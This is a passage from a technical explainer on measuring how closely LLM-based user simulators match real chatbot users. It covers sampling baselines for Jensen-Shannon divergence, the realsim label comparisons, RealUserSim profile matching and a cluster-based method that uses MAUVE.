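The average of (*s* − *p*)² over many samples is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Putting this into the formula gives an average shortfall of [1/(2*n*)] Σ (1 − *p*). The *k* shares *p* add up to 1, so the sum is *k* − 1 and the average shortfall is (*k* − 1)/(2*n*). *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the same expression for the error of a sample's entropy.

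Now take two samples of *n* people from the same population. The entropy of each falls short by (*k* − 1)/(2*n*) on average. The average distribution amounts to a pooled sample of 2*n* people, so its entropy falls short by only (*k* − 1)/(4*n*). The true entropies cancel out, which leaves:

(*k* − 1)/(2*n*) − (*k* − 1)/(4*n*) = (*k* − 1)/(4*n*)

With four reactions and 100 people in each sample, chance alone produces an average JS of 0.0075. The simulator in the example has a JS of 0.128, about 17 times that average. With 500 categories and 5,000 conversations per sample, the formula gives an average of 0.025, close to the 0.028 that Mehri and colleagues measured between two sets of real users on coding tasks.

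If the sample sizes differ, the same reasoning gives a chance distance of (*k* − 1)/8 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *m* is the size of the other sample. A developer can easily generate more simulated conversations, but this only partly makes up for a small human sample. With 100 real customers, even an unlimited number of simulated ones would only halve the chance distance, from 0.0075 to 0.00375, and reducing it further would require more real customers.

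Chance affects the other measures differently. Total variation would average about 0.08 between two samples of 100 people with the shares in the example. The simulator's 0.35 is only about four times as large, compared with 17 times for JS, because JS grows roughly with the square of the difference when the difference is small. Researchers need four times as many people to halve the chance value of total variation, but only twice as many to halve that of JS. So a claim that a simulator is "17 times further away than chance" can't be interpreted unless it names the measure.

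### When the formula fails

The approximation assumes that every category has a reasonable number of observations, and a common rule of thumb is to expect at least five in each. With 500 categories and 100 people, the formula gives 1.25, which is impossible because JS cannot exceed 0.693.

Adding more data may reduce the chance distance only slowly if there are many rare categories. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann studied this with word frequencies in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015). A larger sample of text keeps turning up new words, so *k* grows along with *n*, and the chance distance falls more slowly than 1/*n*. When they drew pairs of samples of about 100,000 words each from the same distribution, the average JS was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a hundred times as large as for a distribution with few rare items. Even in yearly collections of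 around a billion words, chance accounted for about 10 per cent of the measured JS between different years.

Gerlach and colleagues suggest a modified version of JS that gives more weight to frequent words and is less affected by chance. That weighting is a serious drawback for evaluating simulated partners, because the behaviour a simulator misses is often rare. Another option is to merge rare categories into broader ones, though this hides differences within each merged category.

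A cruder way to handle rare behaviours is to compare only which ones occur and ignore how often, but this is risky when the samples differ in size. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) examines the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all observed words that appear in only one of two texts. If one text is longer than the other, the distance stays above zero even when both come from the same source and are extremely long. In the paper's tests on books, JS was much less sensitive to differences in length. A developer who lists the behaviours in 10,000 simulated conversations and compares them with those in 500 real ones would have the same problem.

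The formula also assumes independent observations. Suppose the shop collects 40 messages from each of 10 customers and treats them as 400 observations. The formula gives a chance JS of about 0.002 for four categories. But if each customer reacts the same way in every message, the shop has only 10 independent observations, and the correct figure is about 0.075. Real customers fall between these extremes. Using the number of people or whole conversations as *n* is the safe choice.

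Sampling error also pushes up the distance between people and an imperfect simulator. One correction, the jackknife, removes one observation at a time, recalculates the distance, and uses the average change to estimate what an unlimited sample would give. The dissertation *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2024) shows that the remaining error shrinks with the square of the sample size instead of the sample size itself.

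### Tests and bootstrap intervals

Chance alone can produce distances larger than the expected value of 0.0075, and judging how much larger requires the distribution of JS. *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues, 2002) derives an approximate distribution for random sequences. The 2002 result follows from interpreting JS as a log-likelihood ratio, as described in *Generalization of Entropy Based Divergence Measures for Symbolic Sequence Analysis* (Ré and Azad, 2014). Under this interpretation, JS measures how much better two separate distributions explain the observations than one shared distribution does.

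If both samples come from the same population, 4*n* × JS approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. With four categories, only 5 per cent of values from that distribution exceed 7.81. For two samples of 100 people each, a JS above 7.81/400, or about 0.02, would therefore be unusual if both came from the same population, and the example's 0.128 is far above that.

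For data with many rare categories, the chi-squared test can indicate a difference where none exists. Gerlach and colleagues describe an alternative that doesn't need the chi-squared approximation. The researcher pools the two samples, draws new pairs of samples from the pool, and counts how often their distance is at least as large as the one observed. If this happens in 30 per cent of the draws, the observed distance could easily be due to chance.

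These tests assess whether two populations differ at all. With enough conversations, almost any simulator will fail, since no simulator is perfect. Developers usually need to know how large the difference is and how certain the estimate is. They can use the bootstrap to measure that certainty. From 100 real customers, they draw 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They do the same with the simulated customers and recalculate the distance. After repeating this several thousand times, they report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Wang and colleagues give 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for their similarity scores.

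The bootstrap is awkward for KL. With the example's shares, 2 of 100 simulated customers complain. A redrawn sample omits both about 13 per cent of the time, which makes forward KL infinite unless the researcher smooths the counts. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* notes that JS avoids this problem because it is always finite.

A bootstrap interval for JS can still mislead, because it almost never includes zero, even for two samples from the same population. Resampling the data adds more chance differences to those already there. With four categories and 100 people in each such sample, the original JS averages 0.0075 and the resampled values average about 0.015. Subtracting this excess of about 0.0075 from the original JS corrects the estimate, which then averages about zero, as it should for identical populations.

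### The human–human baseline

Researchers can measure the chance distance with a human–human baseline, the distance between two samples of human conversations, instead of calculating it. This needs fewer assumptions than the formula and works for any distance, including Wasserstein. The two human samples should be as large as the samples used to test the simulator. If a developer splits 100 conversations into halves of 50, the baseline JS will be about twice as large as for two samples of 100, which makes the simulator look better than it is.

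The choice of the second human sample also matters. Randomly splitting one set of conversations measures only sampling error. A separately collected sample, such as the further calls in Williams's telephone study, gives a more realistic idea of how much human behaviour varies, because people recruited in another month or through another website may differ in real ways. But it can also make the baseline too easy to meet. If one group asks about kettles and the other about insurance, even a poor simulator of kettle buyers may seem close to the real buyers by comparison. Mehri and colleagues reduced this problem by pairing each real conversation with one in which a different user had a similar goal.

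Reporting a simulator's distance and the baseline separately, with the sample sizes, is more informative than reporting the distance as a multiple of the baseline, because the multiple depends on the sample size. Suppose the true JS between people and a simulator is 0.12, with four categories. With 100 conversations in each sample, the simulator would appear about 17 times as far from people as they are from one another. With 10,000, it would appear 1,600 times as far, because a baseline from random splits shrinks towards zero while the simulator's distance hardly changes. Some researchers also include a reference point for the other end of the scale, such as the score of uniform guessing.

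A simulator can reach the baseline without being very close to people, because small samples can hide a real difference. With 10 people in each sample and four categories, the JS expected by chance is about 0.075, so a simulator with a true JS of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from real people. A few hundred conversations would easily reveal the difference.

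## Labelling behaviours in matched conversations and comparing their frequencies

A distance between real and simulated behaviour can come from the choice of conversations as well as from the simulator. Suppose, using invented figures, that people mention something personal in 60 per cent of conversations about health and 10 per cent of those about computer hardware. If four in five simulated conversations are about health but only one in five real ones are, a simulator that matches people exactly on each topic will disclose something personal in 50 per cent of its conversations, while real people do so in 20 per cent of theirs. The total variation distance is 0.30, all of it due to the different mix of topics.

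Real groups of chatbot users differ even more than this. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot with those in WildChat. At the end of the study period in 2024, requests to generate text made up 11.6 per cent of Copilot tasks and 55.3 per cent of WildChat tasks. This difference alone means that the total variation distance between the two groups is at least 0.437.

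Researchers can avoid the problem by giving simulators the same tasks that real people had. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) does this with realsim, a framework released in May 2026. Realsim labels the behaviour in the real and simulated conversations and compares how often each label occurs.

### How realsim works

The reference data come from two public collections. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their conversations. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered a million conversations with 25 models from their public chatbot sites. From these, Liu and colleagues selected about 1,000 English conversations in which a person spent at least four turns on a single task. The conversations cover 16 domains, such as nutrition, travel planning and songwriting,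 with 50 to 95 in each.

GPT-4o-mini then summarised each person's task in fewer than 20 words, leaving out personal details. One summary might be "create a resume for an accounts assistant position". The simulator received this summary and pursued the task in a new conversation. The assistant was always GPT-4o-mini without special instructions, so every simulator had the same conversation partner.

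The researchers tested seven simulators. One was UserLM, a small model that Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained to write the user's side of a conversation. The other six were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each run with two kinds of persona. The generic persona was "a human user". The informed persona suited the task, such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes" for a conversation about managing diabetes. The informed personas were generated by GPT-5-mini from the task summaries, so they do not describe the people in the original conversations. The researchers also told all six simulators that people make typos, are lazy about typing and spread information over several messages, and instructed them not to overdo this.

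Every conversation, real or simulated, then goes through the same labelling on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What realsim records | How it compares the results |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The purpose of each message, such as finding a fact or generating text | Total variation distance |
| Feedback | Praise, criticism, a request to try again, continue or clarify, a clarification by the user, or no feedback | Total variation distance |
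| Emotion | One of six emotions, or none, for each sentence | Total variation distance |
| Identity | Mentions of demographics, health, relationships, past events, plans or beliefs | Total variation distance |
| Knowledge | Statements about what the user seems to know and not know | Similarity of meaning |
| Length | Turns and words per conversation | Wasserstein distance |
| Linguistics | Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary | Overall scores |
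| Error | Likely mistakes found by a grammar checker | Wasserstein distance |

Researchers already compared conversation lengths in the days of telephone systems, but comparing emotion, personal disclosure and knowledge is less traditional. These features matter for chatbots because what a user reveals may affect the answer to a medical question, for example.

### What the simulators got wrong

The table shows total variation distances multiplied by 100, followed by the average number of words that the user wrote per conversation.

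| Simulator | Intent | Feedback | Emotion | Identity | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | – | – | – | – | 150 |
| UserLM | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 | 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 | 418 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 29.6 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 77.7 | 524 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 | 659 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 | 2,102 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 23.8 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 57.9 | 309 |
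| Gemma 3, informed | 23.2 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 89.0 | 412 |

Simulated users praised the assistant much more often than real users did, and they expressed more joy. Real users mostly asked for facts or new text, while simulated users often asked how to do something or requested an analysis. A developer who tested a chatbot on these simulators would therefore learn little about how it handles criticism, and would partly be testing the wrong skills.

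GPT-5.2 with an informed persona wrote about 300 words per turn, compared with 21 for real users. Its Wasserstein distance for words was 1,951, almost exactly the difference between the average lengths of simulated and real conversations. So if both sets of conversations are sorted by length, the simulated one is practically never shorter than the real one at the same position, and nearly all of the mismatch comes from the model writing too much.

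A simulator can come close to real users' average grammar error rate and still distribute the errors wrongly between conversations. GPT-5.2 with a generic persona averaged 9.91, closer to the real users' 9.17 than UserLM's 10.77. But its Wasserstein distance from the real users' distribution was 4.02, while UserLM's was only 1.87, which means UserLM matched that distribution more closely.

Informed personas increased the mismatch in personal disclosure for all three models. This is probably because a simulated user with the persona of a newly diagnosed diabetic mentions the diagnosis, whereas a real diabetic may just ask what to eat for breakfast. But the personas also brought the distribution of turns closer to the human one for all three models, and GPT-5.2's expressed emotions then matched the human ones more closely than UserLM's did. So a developer can't assume that a persona makes a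 simulator better or worse in general.

The identity figures need some caution because one conversation can mention both an illness and a daughter, which means the six rates can add up to more than 100 per cent. If the researchers didn't scale the rates to add up to 100 per cent before comparing them, half the sum of the differences could exceed 100. The ranking of simulators by this measure would still hold, but 91.5 would not mean that 91.5 per cent of conversations had to change to match the real ones.

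Liu and colleagues also don't report a human–human baseline, so it's hard to say how good UserLM's 6.7 for feedback is. For the four customer reactions in the earlier example, two samples of 1,000 people would differ by about 2.5 points by chance alone. Two samples of 50 would differ by about 11 points, so the results for individual domains are much less certain than the overall ones.

### Whether behaviour varies with the task

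A simulator can match the overall frequencies while showing behaviours in the wrong domains. To check for this, Liu and colleagues calculated how often each behaviour occurred in each of the 16 domains, then correlated the real and simulated rates. A correlation near 1 means the simulator shows more of a behaviour in the domains where people do. For intent, feedback, emotion and identity, they averaged the correlations over the categories.

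UserLM had the highest correlations for intent (0.92), feedback (0.59) and identity (0.89). Its correlation for emotion was only 0.47, the lowest of the seven, even though its overall distribution of emotions was very close to the human one. Real users express sadness more often when they write songs and poems than when they look for brand names, and UserLM did not reproduce this difference. GPT-5.2 with an informed persona reached 0.73 for emotion.

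The correlations ignore the overall level of a behaviour. A simulator that expressed sadness three times as often as people in every domain would get a correlation of 1, so the correlations can only supplement the distances. They are also imprecise, because with 16 domains a single correlation has to exceed about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Small differences between simulators therefore mean little.

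Results for a single domain can be more useful to a developer than any of these summaries. In job applications, people mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, whereas GPT-4o-mini's simulated requests were about how to improve a resume. UserLM's requests rarely mentioned the former clients and coworkers who appear in real ones. These differences would matter to a company building a tool for job seekers, however well UserLM does on average.

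### When the assistant answers differently

Two conversations matched on task can still diverge. Suppose a customer of the kettle shop once wrote "No, the lid, not the base" because the support agent had misread the complaint. If a new agent understands the complaint at once, a realistic customer has no reason to write that message. The original conversation therefore doesn't determine the right reply at each turn. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues make this point in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), and their evaluation includes a comparison of action frequencies.

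This is a good reason to compare frequencies instead of individual messages, but frequencies also depend on the assistant. The real users in realsim talked to many models, several of them weaker than GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini makes fewer mistakes, even a perfect simulator will complain less than the original users did. Schatzmann and colleagues had the same problem with their telephone systems in 2005.

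However, the new assistant cannot explain most of the mismatch in feedback. UserLM talked to the same assistant, GPT-4o-mini, and had a distance of 6.7, compared with 45.4 when GPT-4o-mini also played the user. Because all seven simulators had the same assistant, comparisons between them are more trustworthy here than the distance of any one simulator from people.

The short task summary also causes differences between the real and simulated conversations. One real user pasted in the case of a diabetic patient with a fever, low blood pressure and a five-day cough, and asked for a diagnosis. UserLM was given only the task of having a patient's case analysed, and it invented a 13-year-old boy with a panic attack. Both users had the same task according to realsim, but they gave the assistant very different problems. A longer summary would fix this but might reveal how the real user behaved.

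Another option is to keep the real conversation and let the simulator write only the next message. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) gives simulators the full history from 4,000 WildChat conversations and tests whether they criticise the assistant where the real user did. The simulator and the real user then respond to the same context, but the simulator never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier messages. *UXBench Pro* (2026) describes a compromise in which the simulator takes over one of 150 real conversations at an early, middle or late point and continues it. The real and simulated versions are identical up to that point.

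### Limits on length

Simulators in realsim had to continue until turn 4 and stop by turn 10. The lower limit matches the reference data, which contain no shorter conversations. But it also prevents realsim from detecting the clearest fault that Ivey and colleagues found: simulated users kept writing when most real users had left after one answer. Conversations of four turns are unusual in WildChat. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.7 turns in its larger, later release.

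The limits also make it easy to come close to the real users' average of 7.01 turns. A simulator that stopped at random, with every turn from 4 to 10 equally likely, would average 7. GPT-4o-mini with a generic persona and GPT-5.2 with an informed one both averaged 7.01, but this is weak evidence of realism, especially as neither tended to have longer conversations in the domains where people did (the correlations for number of turns were 0.18 and −0.28, respectively).

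The researchers placed additional restrictions on UserLM, as its developers recommend. They regenerated any message with fewer than 3 or more than 25 words. This limited UserLM to 250 words per conversation, so its low average of 90 is partly a result of the settings. The researchers also prevented it from starting a message with "I", which rules out openings such as "I have diabetes" and may have reduced its personal disclosure.

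### How accurate the labels are

A language model assigned the labels for intent, feedback, identity and knowledge. The paper identifies the model as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-5-mini in another. To check the labels, Liu and colleagues labelled 90 conversations by hand for intent, feedback and identity. Thirty were real, and GPT-4o-mini played the user in the other 60.

On average, the model found 88 per cent of the intents that the researchers had marked (recall), and 77 per cent of the intents it reported were correct (precision). For feedback, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines recall and precision and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.80 for messages without feedback and 0.78 for explicit praise. The other kinds of feedback were too rare for a reliable check, including explicit criticism, which the model found only 15 times in all 90 conversations. The lack of a reliable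 check on criticism is unfortunate because a shortage of criticism is one of realsim's main findings.

About 4 per cent of the identity decisions were wrong (21 of 540). This isn't comparable with the apparently worse result for intent, because each identity decision was about one kind of information in one conversation, and the correct answer was often that the user hadn't mentioned it. A labeller that always gave that answer would also be right much of the time.

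Labelling errors that are equally common in real and simulated messages can only shrink the distance or leave it unchanged, but errors that are more common in one group can create a distance where none exists. Suppose 20 per cent of both real and simulated messages praise the assistant. If the labeller recognises 95 per cent of the simulated praise, which is explicit and polite, but only 60 per cent of the real praise, which is often just "nice", the measured rates will be 19 and 12 per cent. This 7-point distance is as large as UserLM's whole distance for feedback, though far too small to explain GPT-4o-mini's 45.4. Separate accuracy figures for real and simulated conversations would show whether this happens.

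It also helps to know how well people agree on the labels. Karnam and colleagues had two people label 50 ChatGPT conversations, with a third to settle disagreements, and compared the results with GPT-4o's labels. For personal data, the model was right 79 per cent of the time, and the annotators' agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed its task, and the judges' agreement was only 0.25 on the same scale. No labelling model can be very accurate on such a question, because there is no clear right answer.

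### Overlap with the training data

UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, but it may have been trained on many of the WildChat conversations in realsim. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM on 343,951 WildChat conversations, about 90 per cent of the English ones left after they removed near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and expected UserLM to benefit from it.

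UserLM may benefit from having memorised parts of particular conversations, which is a problem because this would not help it with new ones. It may also benefit from having learned how WildChat users generally write, but that is what its developers intended.

Naous and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. UserLM scored 4.33 on conversations by WildChat users whom they had left out of training. It scored 7.42 on PRISM, a separate collection they had not used for training. The best of the models without such training scored 20.80. UserLM does worse on an unfamiliar population, but still much better than the other models.

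Perplexity, though, measures how well a model predicts real messages, while realsim measures how a simulator behaves in its own conversations. A cleaner test would repeat the realsim comparison with only the users whom Naous and colleagues left out of training, or with a different collection.

### How old the conversations are

The first WildChat release covers April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), and most of its users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The LMSYS conversations are from April to August 2023. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as sessions in which people probed and compared models, which isn't how most people use a chatbot.

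People's habits have changed since then. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that later messages tend to be longer and more structured, with more explicit instructions. Newer reference data could therefore make wordy simulators look somewhat better. But the trend differs between platforms. Hicke and Tomlinson found that over six months of 2024, Bing Copilot users' sentences became longer, while WildChat users' became slightly shorter.

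Personal disclosure may have changed more. Karnam and colleagues collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people from December 2022 to January 2026 and found personal data in 35 per cent of conversations. Disclosure became more common and more varied over that period. WildChat users also knew that researchers would collect their conversations, so they may have held back. For both reasons, simulators' excess disclosure would probably be smaller in a comparison with recent, private conversations.

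A larger WildChat release runs to July 2025 and includes users of GPT-4o and o1, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). But Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat contains too many heavy users to represent ordinary ones, and that many of its later entries are automated requests made from templates. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers use recent conversations from their own chatbot where they can.

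### Matching one person at a time

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, use a similar set of matched conversations but compare the users pair by pair. They extract the task from a real WildChat conversation and have GPT-4o pursue it with a GPT-4o assistant. A third copy of GPT-4o, which is not told which conversation is which, then judges whether the real and simulated users match on each of five dimensions.

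The researchers tested the simulator with and without a profile of the original user. The profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as using "hmm" when hesitating, with examples from the user's messages. The table shows the percentage of matches in 600 conversations.

| Dimension | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2 | 39.0 |
| Writing style | 6.2 | 26.2 |
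| Technical knowledge | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| Way of sharing information | 7.7 | 36.0 |
| Pacing | 6.5 | 32.0 |
| Average | 24.2 | 45.3 |

Including technical knowledge in the average makes the simulator without profiles look better than it was on the other behaviours. When technical knowledge is excluded, adding profiles raises the average match rate from 6.9 to 33.3 per cent, so two thirds of the remaining comparisons still failed.

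Part of the gain may come from information about the test conversation. Zhu and colleagues removed examples taken from that conversation, which left 150 of the 600 profiles with no examples. But these 150 users had only one conversation on record, so their instructions still came from the conversation the simulator was supposed to match. For them, the test shows whether GPT-4o can follow a description of a conversation, which is easier than predicting how someone will behave in a new one.

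A match rate should fall when simulated people are swapped, unlike a distributional distance. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested this in *CUEing User Simulators* with their own simulator, which also uses instructions based on a recorded conversation. When they gave each simulated user somebody else's instructions, the match rate fell from 38 to 21 per cent. The 21 per cent is also a useful baseline, because it is how often the judge finds a match between a simulated user and the wrong person.

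A match rate of 26 per cent for writing style doesn't show whether the other 74 per cent were too formal, too casual or a mixture of the two. With realsim, a developer can at least see which labels are too common. Zhu and colleagues also give no human–human baseline, such as how often two conversations by the same person would count as a match, so it is unclear what rate a perfect simulator would achieve.

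The benefit of profiles depends on the model. Kantharuban and Mueller retested RealUserSim in October 2026 on customer-service tasks, leaving out the example messages. Profiles raised the match rate from 28 to 42 per cent with GPT-5.4 Mini, but lowered it from 23 to 14 per cent with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. But on a second measure, which compares writing style numerically instead of asking a judge, profiles raised Gemini's similarity from 0.08 to 0.30.

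## Grouping whole conversations into kinds of behaviour

Realsim can find differences only in the behaviours on its list of labels. It also compares each dimension separately, so it can miss odd combinations. A simulated population may have the right shares of curt customers and of complaints even if all its complaints come from polite customers, which would be strange in a real shop. In May 2026, Mehri and colleagues published a method that describes each user's behaviour as a whole. An algorithm sorts the conversations into groups, and the researchers compare how often real and simulated users fall into each one.

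### The method step by step

The reference data are WildChat conversations, each with a short statement of the user's goal. A simulator pursues the same goal in a new conversation with a fixed assistant. The comparison then has five steps.

1. A language model reads each conversation, real or simulated, and describes the user's behaviour on six facets.
2. An embedding model converts the combined description into a list of 1,024 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so each conversation becomes a point with similar users close by.
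3. An algorithm called k-means divides all the points, real and simulated together, into 500 clusters.
4. For each cluster, the researchers calculate the share of real conversations that fall into it (*p*) and the share of simulated ones (*q*).
5. They compare the two lists of 500 shares using forward KL, backward KL and JS.

| Facet | What the model describes |
|---|---|
| Requests | How fully the user specifies a request and divides the goal between messages |
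| Responses | Whether the user engages with the answers, and how they accept, reject or correct them |
| Context | What background the user gives, and whether it comes at the start or later |
| Communication style | Tone, length, formatting, greetings and thanks |
| DAMSL dialogue acts | The function of each message, such as a statement, a question or an acceptance |
| SGD dialogue acts | One or more of 12 labels for each message, such as "inform", "request" or "thank" |

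The last two facets use existing schemes for annotating dialogue. For all six, the model has to leave out the subject of the conversation, so "Terse, states the whole problem at once, gives no thanks" could describe someone with a broken kettle or a broken Python script.

K-means forms the clusters by placing 500 centres among the points and assigning each point to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and repeats both steps until little changes. The result depends on where the centres start, so the researchers ran it five times and kept the run with the tightest clusters.

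Clustering real and simulated users together helps reveal invented behaviour, because simulated users who behave like nobody in the reference data can form a cluster of their own, where *q* is high and *p* is close to zero. If the clusters came from real users alone, these simulated users would be assigned to the nearest human cluster and look normal. However, joint clustering gives each simulator a slightly different set of clusters, which is one reason to give small differences between simulators little weight.

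KL and JS ignore how far apart the clusters are. A simulator whose users are all slightly too polite could therefore score as badly as one whose users are all abusive, if real users rarely fall into either cluster.

### The link to image generators and MAUVE

The clustering step comes from work on other kinds of generated content. In 2018, Sajjadi and colleagues proposed judging image generators by precision and recall. Pillutla and colleagues adapted the approach to text in 2021 with MAUVE, a metric that compares the clusters that human-written and machine-written texts fall into. Mehri and colleagues apply it to descriptions of behaviour instead of to the text itself.

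MAUVE combines the two kinds of fault in one score. It mixes the two distributions in every possible proportion λ, from 0 to 1, and measures how far each is from the mixture:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

*x* = exp(−*c* KL(Q‖R)), *y* = exp(−*c* KL(P‖R))

Here *c* is a scaling constant. Behaviour that the simulator adds lowers *x*, and behaviour that it leaves out lowers *y*. Each λ gives one point on a curve, and the score is the area under that curve, which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for very different ones. In the earlier example with complaints and praise, an equal mixture gives *x* = 0.55 and *y* = 0.51 if *c* is 5.

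MAUVE is poor at comparing bad simulators because its exponential maps all large distances to scores near zero. On writing tasks, the 24 simulators Mehri and colleagues tested all had MAUVE scores between 0.006 and 0.054. Their JS values ranged from 0.41 to 0.66, which separates them much better.

### How far 24 simulators were from real users

The researchers tested seven closed models, 15 open-weight models and two models trained specifically to play users. Each simulator attempted 5,000 coding goals and 5,000 writing goals, with Qwen3.5-122B as the assistant. The table shows JS for some of the simulators.

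| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users (baseline) | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.343 | 0.537 |
| UserLM (trained) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
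| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

These are large distances. JS is at most 0.693 times the total variation distance, so at least 35 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's coding conversations and at least 67 per cent of its writing conversations would have to move to a different cluster to match the real ones. Every simulator had a larger JS on writing than on coding, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The order of the top three on coding is uncertain because their JS values are only 0.002 apart. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 5,000 conversations on each side, sampling error alone could easily shift a JS of this size by about 0.005.

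Larger models were usually closer to real users. JS on coding fell steadily with size in the Gemma family, from 0.435 to 0.297, and the larger gpt-oss model beat the smaller one. But Llama 3.1 8B did better than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Mehri and colleagues call the trend among the smaller Qwen3.5 models inconsistent. Much of the inconsistency comes from the 35B model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word. Without it, JS on coding falls with each increase in size, from 0.608 for the 2B model to 0.433 for the 27B model.

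Training a model to play users can make up for its small size. The two simulators trained this way, UserLM and humanlm-opinion, have only 8 billion parameters each. UserLM was the closest of all to real users on writing, though it had an advantage because its training data overlap with the test conversations. humanlm-opinion, which learned through reinforcement learning to reproduce the thinking behind people's responses, matched the best closed models on coding but not on writing.

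As with realsim, part of each simulator's distance may come from the short goals and the change of assistant, since the real users had talked to ChatGPT rather than Qwen. The baseline doesn't include these effects because it compares only real users of ChatGPT. Measuring the effect of the assistant would have required real people to pursue the same goals with Qwen.

### Results for each facet

Mehri and colleagues also repeated the analysis for each facet separately. These are the JS values on coding.

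| Facet | Real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | UserLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| Responses | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.408 |
| Context | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.356 |
| DAMSL dialogue acts | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.429 | 0.431 |
| SGD dialogue acts | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.627 | 0.505 |
| All six combined | 0.028 | 0.246 | 0.248 | 0.349 |

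Gemini 3.1 Pro asks for things much as real users do but writes in a very different style. UserLM does the opposite, so a developer who cares about tone might prefer it even though its combined score on coding is worse.

The last row looks too low. Adding facets can't make two populations more alike, so the true distance for all six facets can't be smaller than the distance for one of them. Yet Gemini's combined JS is less than half its JS for style. The method must be losing differences when it compresses six descriptions into one point and then into one of 500 clusters. Apart from sampling error, merging conversations into clusters can only reduce the measured distance or leave it unchanged. The combined JS therefore understates how differently simulators behave, and a developer should look at the separate facets too.

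The results for SGD dialogue acts are hard to interpret because even two groups of real users are 0.321 apart. For coding, forward KL is usually higher than backward KL on this facet, and the researchers conclude that simulators miss some of the variety in real users' dialogue acts. But the comparison between real users has the same imbalance (0.630 forward and 0.414 backward), so the simulators' imbalance may come from the method. The evidence from writing is better because the baseline there is balanced, at 0.490 and 0.501, while GPT-5.4 has a forward KL of 0.792 and a backward KL of 0.638.

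### Which behaviours go missing and which are invented

The clusters also help identify what a simulator gets wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the researchers sorted the clusters by whether they contained mostly real users (missed behaviour), mostly simulated users (invented behaviour) or a rough balance of the two. They then looked for words and word pairs that were common in the descriptions of one kind of cluster and rare in the others.

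Gemini reproduced problem-solving behaviour fairly well. Its simulated users asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors. It did not reproduce terse, authoritative users who treated the assistant purely as a tool. The behaviour it invented was mostly friendliness, with typical terms such as "thanks awesome", "consistent positivity" and "formal pleasantries".

The list of missed behaviour also contains "does respond" and "evaluation occurred", which seem odd things for simulators to lack. The researchers removed common words before counting, probably including "not" and "no". If so, the original descriptions were of users who did *not* respond to the assistant and conversations in which *no* evaluation occurred. That would fit Ivey and colleagues' finding that simulated users keep writing when many real ones would have left after the first answer.

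This analysis covers one model and one task. It also relies on Qwen's descriptions, so a term such as "authoritative" reflects Qwen's vocabulary as well as how people behave.

### Mixing two simulators

If one simulator never complains and another complains twice as often as people do, using each for half of the conversations gives the right number of complaints. Mehri and colleagues tried this by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. The table compares the JS of the mixture with that of the better simulator on its own.

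| Pair | Coding: mixture | Coding: better one alone | Writing: mixture | Writing: better one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.246 | 0.459 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120b and UserLM | 0.309 | 0.343 | 0.438 | 0.411 |
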